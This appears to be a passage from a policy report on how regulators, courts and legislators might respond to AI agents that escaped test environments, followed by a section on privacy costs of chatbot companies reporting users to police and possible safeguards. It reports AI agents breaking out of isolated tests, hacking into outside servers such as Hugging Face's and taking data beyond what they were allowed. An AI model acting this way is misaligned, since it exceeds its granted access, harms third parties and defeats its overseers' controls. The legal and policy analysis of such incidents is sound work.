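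The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. If the Commission had received the reply that Bonta describes, it could have started proceedings for a fine over that reply alone.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the act. The Commission could probably still demand documents about the July attack, but it would struggle to fine a company for conduct that predates its power to fine. The act also largely exempts the testing of a model that its developer has never put on the market, and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype. The Commission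 does not appear to have fined any model developer under these powers yet.

California's SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but nobody appears to have paid a penalty under it. In February, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denies this and says the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Because the law holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, vague wording gives them a useful defence. The state would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

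Canada's Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission. It could summon witnesses, demand documents, send inspectors with a court warrant and issue orders with the force of Federal Court orders, according to the law firm Torys. The maximum fine would be 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the previous year or $20 million, whichever is greater, and nobody would go to prison. The government would first have to appoint the commission's members and write much of the detail in regulations.

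For a company with an invented revenue of $50 billion, the largest fines would be:

| Law | Can officials test the model? | Can they order it off the market? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | $1.5 billion |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | They can get data and inspect, but the bill is not built around model testing | They can issue compliance orders | $2.5 billion |

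The Canadian fine is the largest, but it would probably not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The bill covers what chatbots tell people, such as when they encourage suicide or pose as doctors, rather than break-ins by agents during tests.

### Fines, orders and suspensions

Bonta's lawsuit makes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to a whole community. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit doesn't rest on SB 53, and a state official had already said that law did not require a report of the breach.

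The size of the fine depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counts once against each of the two named defendants, the total is 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safety, the maximum fine would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The allegation of false safety claims may therefore affect the fine more than the attack itself.

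The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company tests models. Nuisance law can support expensive orders. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that made paint companies pay to clean up lead paint in homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly has to persuade a judge that OpenAI knew the danger. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, which gives his argument some support.

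Suspending a model is a harsher sanction, and authorities have taken similar steps. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI made changes. In 2021 an FTC settlement required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Both cases concerned personal data, and no general federal law appears to let an American agency withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

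### Asking a judge to halt development

Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, mainly over ChatGPT's effect on children and its alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The suit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Uthmeier requested the restriction on development as a temporary injunction on 28 September. He also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop it from prolonging conversations, among other requests listed in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

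Uthmeier relies heavily on AI leaders' public statements. Altman had called for countries to cooperate on safety because development was moving so fast, and Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI has asked the government "to tie them to the mast". But a company can want rules for its whole industry without consenting to an order that binds only itself, which is roughly how OpenAI responded.

The request also has a legal weakness. To get an early injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money couldn't repair later. Florida's original case is about a product people already use, while the order would stop research on models nobody has used. OpenAI can also point out that it had paused training its most capable models three days before the motion. Uthmeier can reply that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

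Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending on 12 November, and no ruling appears to have followed. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They too want more than money, including an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

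On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, went further and filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to immediately ban each company from developing or releasing any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Like Bonta, they rely on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance.

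The nonprofits must first show that they are allowed to sue. That law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs has some chance. The order itself is the bigger difficulty. A judge would need a way to measure capability, and a new model may be better than the old one at programming but worse at chemistry. The judge could appoint an expert monitor and fine a company that disobeyed, but would in effect be running AI policy for five companies. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

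### How a ban on superintelligence would work

Legislators could make that decision instead. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI systems that are superintelligent or have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

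Enforcement would depend mainly on the list of precursors because, if the bill's supporters are right about the danger, prosecuting a company after it has built a superintelligence would be useless. Officials would have to test unfinished models for the listed traits, which requires access to laboratories during training. To make sure that nobody was training elsewhere, they would also need the chip records and searches that a treaty would require. The large American developers would be easy to supervise because their locations are known.

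Reason objects that the traits already describe today's models. If so, the new department would have to start by acting against products that many people use every day, and it would face heavy pressure to interpret the list narrowly. Prosecutors would also have a problem if a trait appeared unexpectedly during training, because the developer could say it never meant to build a banned system.

The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to define, but it would still be hard to distinguish forbidden tools from useful ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI for much of their programming.

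### Crimes that nobody intended

A human who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face could go to prison. The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the law assumes a human intended the break-in. Under American law, a company commits a crime through its employees, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

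The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the attack to the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he never meant to cause damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had written the program to get into other people's machines. The comparison fails on intent, because OpenAI built a test in which agents were supposed to attack targets inside a closed network, and it tried, though poorly, to keep them there.

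In Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue*, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr argue that the act's provision on reckless damage could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside. But the provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor would therefore still have to find a person who intended the access, even if the damage was only reckless. The same problem affects civil claims under the act, because the victim has to prove that the act was violated.

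The act works much better when a company sends its agent somewhere on purpose. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers (Wu, 2026). Perplexity knew where its agent was going, and Amazon had told the company to stop.

The FBI has not announced an investigation of the 2026 break-ins. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). Under that approach, the bureau is unlikely to pursue OpenAI. Florida opened a criminal investigation of the company in April over the university shooting, but no charges appear to have followed. In September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called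 for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which suggests he doubts that existing law is enough.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the hacking law to "AI agent operators", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Congress could also drop the requirement of intent for some offences, as it has done before. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into a warehouse full of food. Nobody claimed he intended this, but he had the authority to fix the problem and didn't. He was fined $250, and courts tolerate crimes that don't require intent partly because the penalties are small.

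Obstruction may be the charge that should worry executives most, because it does not depend on what an AI agent intended. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a hack. If an employee deletes the logs that the states have told OpenAI to keep, or lies to the FTC about a break-in, prosecutors would have a human suspect with an obvious motive.

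### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Someone who sues for damages doesn't usually need to prove intent. Suppose a company leaves an agent to fix bugs overnight, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get a file it wants. Nobody asked it to. Three possible rules decide whether the company has to pay:

- Negligence asks whether it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
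- Recklessness asks whether it knew of a serious risk and went ahead regardless.
- Strict liability ignores how careful it was and asks only whether its agent caused the harm.

The answers depend on what happened before the break-in:

| What the company did | Intent | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and monitored the agent, which escaped through a flaw nobody knew about | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
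| Left the agent online by mistake | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Saw earlier agents getting out and carried on | No | Arguably | Very probably | Yes |
| Sent the agent, knowing that it would break in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's first four cases look most like the second row, because a setup error had connected its tests to the internet. OpenAI's case initially fit the first row, but it fit the third by 27 June, when its staff let the test continue despite the warning.

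In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, law professor Weil doubts that a negligence claim would succeed. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise, OpenAI would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised him well. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. Weil thinks that relaxing the safeguards for the test may have been reasonable, given the test's value, and notes that OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

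He was writing within days of OpenAI's first disclosure. The facts that have emerged since, especially the missed warnings and missing monitoring, make negligence much easier to argue. Future defendants will find it even harder to contest. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Calo doesn't expect a criminal case to succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness.

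The nonprofits cite a California law that bars a defendant who developed an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still argue that it was careful, so the law helps a plaintiff much more in the lower rows of the table than in the first.

Weil would prefer strict liability, the rule that applies to people who keep wild animals. A security executive made a similar comparison in the Los Angeles Times, saying that the owner of a tiger is responsible for not locking its cage. But if liability depends on failing to lock the cage, a company that takes good precautions pays nothing. Under strict liability, a tiger's owner generally pays for the harm it does even if the cage was securely locked, because he chose to keep a tiger.

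The strongest reason for strict liability is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care looks like for these systems, so a court would be guessing at a standard. One objection is that strict liability might punish companies for testing. OpenAI had removed the safeguards to find out how dangerous its models were, and a company that must pay for every escape may test less. But it would also have to pay for any harm an untested model caused after release, which is usually a much larger risk. Strict liability seems the better rule for break-ins, at least while developers cannot reliably predict what their agents will do.

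Even a perfect liability rule would have cost OpenAI nothing in July, because Hugging Face has said it won't sue for now. Such a rule would also do little about the worst outcomes. Athrappully reports that Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of bankruptcy is the same whether it would owe $1 trillion or $50 trillion. For harm on that scale, governments have to rely on rules that apply before the harm occurs.

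### Developers in other countries

A judge in Florida can enforce an order against OpenAI because the company has offices, money and customers in the United States. A developer with none of these can ignore such an order. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights, and no fine or recall can retrieve an open-weight model once people have copies.

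The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, and requires foreign developers to appoint a representative there. This works for companies that want European customers. For other companies, governments have blunter tools, such as cutting off their supply of chips or charging individuals, who may avoid arrest by staying in their own country.

Foreign governments may also need to investigate American AI companies. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Australian officials who want to investigate need records that are in California, and OpenAI has given even California's attorney general very little. Schneier thinks the attack on Hugging Face would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

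### Do regulators have the expertise?

An attorney general's office has few people who can interpret an AI agent's logs. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its first four cases, using its own tools and staff who knew how the tests worked. If OpenAI handed over a similar number, Bonta's office would need outside experts to analyze them. The FTC's interest in METR suggests that the agency has seen the same problem.

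Experts of this kind are scarce, and many of them work for the companies or depend on them for access to models. The EU can appoint outside experts and demand source code, but these powers are useful only if it can find experts to appoint. An American regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep their logs in a standard, searchable form. An investigator could then search for every connection to an outside server without asking the company which ones mattered.

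States also have money at stake. Investors put $366 billion of AI-related venture capital into California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a less confident official might hesitate to ask a judge to close laboratories that help balance the state's budget.

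### States against Washington

President Trump has mostly asked AI companies to police themselves. Their leaders signed a nonbinding safety agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026, and the FTC confirmed its investigation the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation is broadly consistent with Trump's approach, because he has also said that the government can use existing laws against companies whose AI does harm. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone.

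The administration has been more hostile to state regulation. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, began to consider whether it could override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed a general law that would.

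If Congress overrode only state laws written for AI, SB 53 could disappear, but the suits in California and Florida might continue because they rely on older consumer-protection and nuisance laws that apply to every business. Opposition to Washington's approach also crosses party lines. Uthmeier and Marshall are Republicans, and the order Uthmeier wants would restrict OpenAI far more than anything in SB 53.

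OpenAI has a fair complaint that a judge in Highlands County, Florida, could halt research in San Francisco while judges in nine other states impose different conditions and its competitors carry on as before. A single federal regulator with the EU's powers to see documents, test models and withdraw them would be fairer to the companies and probably more effective. But Congress has not created one, and the states are the only US authorities that have taken OpenAI to court over the July attack. Overriding them now would leave the matter to the FTC, which has so far announced no action.

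## Effects on privacy and free expression, and possible safeguards

The search for dangerous users affects everyone who uses a chatbot, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, while the inquiries into OpenAI mostly burden one company. Because of the search, people may avoid lawful or helpful conversations, the police may investigate innocent people, suspicion may fall more heavily on some groups than others, and officials may start using powers meant for grave threats against lesser ones.

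### Avoiding lawful conversations

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people keep quiet because they think someone is watching. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Millions of people learned this at about the same time, so researchers could compare people's behavior before and after.

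Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the views over 32 months of 48 Wikipedia articles that matched a government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million after them. Without the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, views dropped by nearly 25% in June 2013. They had been rising before that month and declined afterwards.

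Surveillance can't explain the whole drop, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month, roughly 10 percentage points less. Penney also compared the 30 terrorism articles that raters considered most sensitive with articles about security agencies. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26%, while views of the security articles did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

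That comparison is weaker than it looks. After Penney removed two security articles with erratic traffic, the others showed a 19% drop, which was still not statistically significant, and a further correction reduced it to 7%. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations. Some people probably stopped reading, but it is unclear how many.

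Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker ran a similar test on Google, with 282 search terms in 11 countries. According to the abstract on The Living Library, people became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney puts the fall at about 5%. The statistics blog post *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (StatsChat, 2014) accepts that the change was real but calls it a "wild exaggeration" to say Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

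The effect may be larger when people also fear punishment. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) describes a study that found that after a new national security law, Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political topics.

The evidence on chatbots so far concerns attitudes. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Each person also judged 30 hypothetical cases of chats being shared. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was advertising or fighting terrorism. People objected less only if the company had asked for consent,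 made the chats anonymous or removed personal details, steps a company can hardly take when it reports someone to the police.

These results could mean that people worry about privacy but keep using ChatGPT as before. But the survey covered only current ChatGPT users, so it missed anyone who had stopped, and it did not ask what users leave out of their conversations. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study about reproductive health, some women feared that the government would subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot would flag them.

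No study appears to have measured whether people changed what they told chatbots after the Tumbler Ridge case became public. OpenAI could repeat Penney's test on its own records by counting conversations about topics such as violent thoughts before and after the news broke.

Some people who tell an AI about violent thoughts are looking for help. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fear of forced intervention led patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. If people with violent thoughts react the same way, a reporting policy could deter some of the conversations it relies on.

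### Innocent people under investigation

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States built a system to collect tips about ordinary behaviour that might point to terrorism. Police officers, security guards and members of the public send the tips to fusion centres, which are state and city offices where local police and federal agencies share information. Officials call the tips suspicious activity reports, the same name that banks use, but these reports describe behaviour rather than payments. The centres pass some of them to the FBI's eGuardian database, according to *Fusion centers too much bad information* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

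Under the national standard of 2009, a tip had to describe behaviour "reasonably indicative" of preparation for terrorism or another crime. The standard's examples included crimes, such as theft and breaking into a restricted site, and usually legal acts, such as taking photographs, asking about a building's security or acquiring unusual expertise. People applying the standard, much like a chatbot's classifier, had to recognise a plan from actions that harmless people also take.

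Five men challenged the standard in *Gill v. Department of Justice*. One of them, James Prigoff, was a photographer in his eighties who had tried to photograph a famous painted gas tank in Boston. Counter-terrorism officers later came to his home in California. Another had tried to buy a large number of computers from a shop. The men argued that an older federal rule required reasonable suspicion before police could share such information. In 2019 an appeals court ruled for the government without having to decide whether the tips were useful. It held that the government could adopt the standard without public consultation and had not acted arbitrarily.

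A US Senate subcommittee had examined that question in 2012, though it looked mainly at the intelligence reports fusion centres sent to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), not at the tips. It reviewed more than a year of these reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or stopped a plot, according to FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012). Many were irrelevant, and some repeated old news stories. The ACLU's *Intelligence Effort Named Citizens, Not Terrorists* recounts that the subcommittee also found DHS had indefinitely kept reports it had judged improper to circulate.

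DHS disputed the findings. Its officials credited the centres with helping to uncover several plots, including a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). The subcommittee's parent committee also defended the centres, saying they had played a "significant role" in many recent terrorism cases. *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* (Dansky, 2012), written for the ACLU, criticises that statement.

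The subway case is weak evidence that the tips are useful, because the FBI was already following the main plotter after spies intercepted his email. Fusion centres may well have helped with such cases by looking up records quickly. That would be a good reason to let agencies share information about known suspects, but not to collect reports on photographers. Some people inside the system also doubted the tips' value. A survey of fusion centres concluded that too many tips were burying them in "white noise", according to the ACLU's *HSPI Survey Criticizes Fusion Centers' Analytical Capabilities*.

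### Unequal suspicion

The improper reports that the Senate subcommittee found included one about a speaker at a mosque and another about a Muslim group's list of recommended books. Police had filed a tip titled "Suspicious Male Subject in Possession of Flight Simulator Game" about one of the men in the *Gill* case, a convert to Islam. These examples show that religion influenced some reports, but not how often.

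A chatbot company could produce the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of one group of users and 0.1% of everyone else. If the group makes up a tenth of all users, it would receive a quarter of the false flags. The group might be refugees discussing a war at home, or people with a mental illness that gives them violent thoughts. Overall accuracy would still look excellent, so nobody would notice the disparity unless they checked each group separately.

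That check is difficult because providers generally don't record a user's religion, ethnicity or health. An auditor could instead run matched test conversations that differ only in those details, such as the same angry message about a landlord from a user who mentions going to church and from one who mentions going to a mosque. If the classifier or the reviewers treat the two differently, the company can fix the problem.

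### How powers spread

Fusion centres were set up to deal with terrorism, but most now also handle ordinary crime and natural disasters, because few places have enough terrorism to occupy a centre full time. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, expects governments' uses of access to chatbot conversations to expand in the same way. She says that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find another reason to want it (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*).

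AI companies would hardly need a new law to report users for more kinds of conduct. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large American companies and found that only OpenAI limited its referrals to risks to life or physical safety, and only if its safety notice is read as overriding its broader privacy policy. Anthropic's policy also covers serious harm to property, and Microsoft's lets it report crimes against itself. Most of these policies would not stop a company from reporting a user over a stolen laptop, for example. However, the researchers judged the documents themselves, and the three who did so disagreed on about 15% of the judgements. The companies may also report less in practice than their policies allow.

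Police can also use a report for a purpose other than the one it was made for. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had reported her messages to prevent an attack, but they became the basis for charging her with making written threats. Cheon and colleagues argue that using a conversation to punish someone needs a separate justification, and they doubt that words typed only to an AI always count legally as a threat.

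Old records make it easier for a government to change what it looks for. Providers can keep chats that staff have reviewed for up to three years after the user deletes them, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. One provider keeps its safety classifiers' scores for a conversation for up to seven years. A score from 2026 could therefore still be on file in 2033, when the government may be interested in different things.

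### Private chats and online-harms law

Canadians have debated these risks more openly than people in most countries. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, some people wanted to add chatbots to the Online Harms Act, a social media bill that had died in Parliament in 2025. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed the idea.

Geist points out in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that the bill dealt with posts that can spread to a large audience, while a chatbot conversation has no audience. The bill exempted private messages. It also did not make companies search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse. The government had added those protections after critics attacked a 2021 plan for monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Finding dangerous users in private chats would mean removing those protections. Geist sees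 little difference between typing something into a chatbot and typing it into a search engine or an email. He would rather make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

Taylor Owen, who directs McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, gave the best reply to Osman. He said companies are already monitoring people's conversations, and without regulation nobody knows how, or on what terms. Refusing to regulate therefore leaves the monitoring in place and gives up the chance to limit it. Owen's centre wants chatbot companies to assess risks, publish their plans for reducing them and follow design standards enforced by an independent regulator. The centre's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* also warns against starting with a duty to report, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

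Owen is right, though a law could make the monitoring harder to stop. Geist's comparison with email is incomplete because a chatbot company, unlike an email provider, decides how its product responds to someone who describes an attack. A regulator can set rules for that response without asking anyone to send the chat to the police.

Bill C-34 mostly follows this middle course by requiring companies to interrupt dangerous conversations but not to report them. Geist (2026) welcomed that choice in *Everything All At Once*, but noted that the bill requires a review after five years, which must consider whether to make companies notify the police. Cheng reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has defended the bill's balance by noting that it does not apply to private messaging apps such as WhatsApp, but this will not reassure people who regard chatbots as equally private.

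Geist told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that there was "much to support" in the bill. But he counted 50 important decisions that it leaves for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by a regulator that does not exist yet. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* lists examples. People can't judge how well a law will protect them if officials will write most of the protections after it passes.

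### Safeguards and their costs

Every safeguard in this table has a price, and some reduce only one of the four harms:

| Safeguard | Harm it mainly reduces | Cost in speed or detection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list of harms | Spread to lesser matters, avoidance | Misses serious crimes that are not on the list |
| Human review before a referral | Investigation of innocent people | Minutes to days for each case, and reviewers may dismiss a real planner |
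| Judge's approval before police read the chats | Investigation of innocent people, spread to lesser matters | Hours or days, unless there is an exception for emergencies |
| Limits on retention and reuse | Spread to lesser matters, avoidance | Police cannot connect an old chat with a new warning |
| Later notice to the person | Investigation of innocent people | No delay, but a planner learns that the police know about him |
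| Appeal | Investigation of innocent people, unequal suspicion | Staff time, and a dangerous user may talk his way back |
| Independent audit | Unequal suspicion | No delay to cases, but more people read private chats |
| Published error rates | Investigation of innocent people, unequal suspicion | No delay, but attackers may learn what the system misses |
| Expiry date | Spread to lesser matters | Detection may stop if legislators fail to renew the law |

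Limiting police referrals to a narrow list of grounds is the safeguard that sacrifices the least safety, because grave threats can still be referred. Cheon and colleagues would limit referrals to serious harm to life or physical safety. They would normally also require an imminent danger and an identifiable target, but would make an exception if a person has confirmed concrete preparations and a realistic intent to attack. They would send people at risk of suicide to crisis services instead of the police, which should make the users who most need to talk less likely to avoid doing so.

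Only OpenAI clearly states that people decide whether to make a referral. Human review is worth the time in nearly every case, since a reviewer can read a conversation in minutes. But it means a stranger reads the chat, which is a loss of privacy even if the reviewer dismisses the flag.

Requiring a judge's approval is harder. Police already need a warrant to demand chats, but not to read chats that a company volunteers. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Canada's Parliament, has proposed a bill under which a judge would decide whether officials may obtain personal information. Judges could similarly decide whether police may read someone's chats if companies volunteered only a name and a reason for concern. If someone may die within hours, the company should send the relevant messages at once and a judge should review the decision afterwards.

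Limiting the reuse of information would do more than any other safeguard to keep investigative powers from spreading to other purposes. Under US law, prosecutors already cannot use addiction treatment records against a patient without consent or a court order. Parliament or Congress could apply the same rule to voluntarily disclosed chats, with an exception for the violent crime that prompted the report. Retention limits have a greater drawback, because old reports sometimes turn out to be useful. Keeping reports for a few months in dismissed cases and longer in unresolved ones would be a reasonable compromise.

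None of the six companies promises to tell users afterwards that it reported them. Without notice, a person can't appeal, correct a mistake or complain that the police misused a chat. Notice could increase avoidance, since Wikipedia's readers changed their behaviour only after they learned about the surveillance. But that doesn't justify secrecy, because people who find out from a newspaper will trust the company even less.

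The history of fusion centres is a strong argument for outside audits. DHS had commissioned an assessment that found sweeping deficiencies in the centres. When the Senate subcommittee asked for it, the department first denied that it existed, according to FCW. An auditor should be able to see the referrals and what the police found, and to publish the share of referrals that turned out to be harmless, broken down by group where possible. Publishing that figure would not help attackers the way publishing the exact phrases that trigger a flag would.

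An expiry date makes legislators look at those figures, but it rarely ends a power. Congress gave Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications, an expiry date but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Still, renewal debates give critics a chance to demand changes. A review like the one in Bill C-34 is weaker because the law continues even if nobody acts on the review.

### A novelist wrongly flagged

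Suppose a novelist is writing a thriller about a poisoned water supply. She keeps her chapters on her own computer and uses a chatbot only for research, without mentioning the book. Over three weeks she asks the same questions as the man in the water-plant example, about one plant's chlorine, night staff and police response times, and a classifier flags her.

The narrow list doesn't help her, because any list would include mass poisoning. A human reviewer reads all three weeks of questions and finds no innocent explanation, so the company sends the police her name and two sentences about its concern. Within an hour, an officer finds that she has published four thrillers, has no criminal record and lives 900 miles from the plant. If he still wanted to read the chats, a judge would probably refuse permission. He closes the case without visiting her.

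Her chats also mention that she pays her cleaner in cash and once took a friend's prescription pills. The police never see this, and the limits on reuse would stop them from using it if they did. After 90 days they delete her name. The company then writes to her, and after she appeals, it restores her account and deletes the flag and the safety score. When the auditor later finds that many of the wrongly reported users are writers, the company tells its reviewers to search for a user's published work before making a referral. She is counted as a false positive in the error rate, but the expiry date does not help her personally.

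She has still lost some privacy, because a stranger has read her research and a police officer has looked into her life. She may research her next book somewhere else.

The man who asked the same questions would get the same treatment at first. If his brother has called the police, an officer will find a record of that call during the same one-hour check and can ask a judge for the chats that afternoon, so the safeguards delay the investigation by a few hours. If his brother has said nothing and the man has no record, the officer may well close his case too, and 90 days later the police will no longer have his name.
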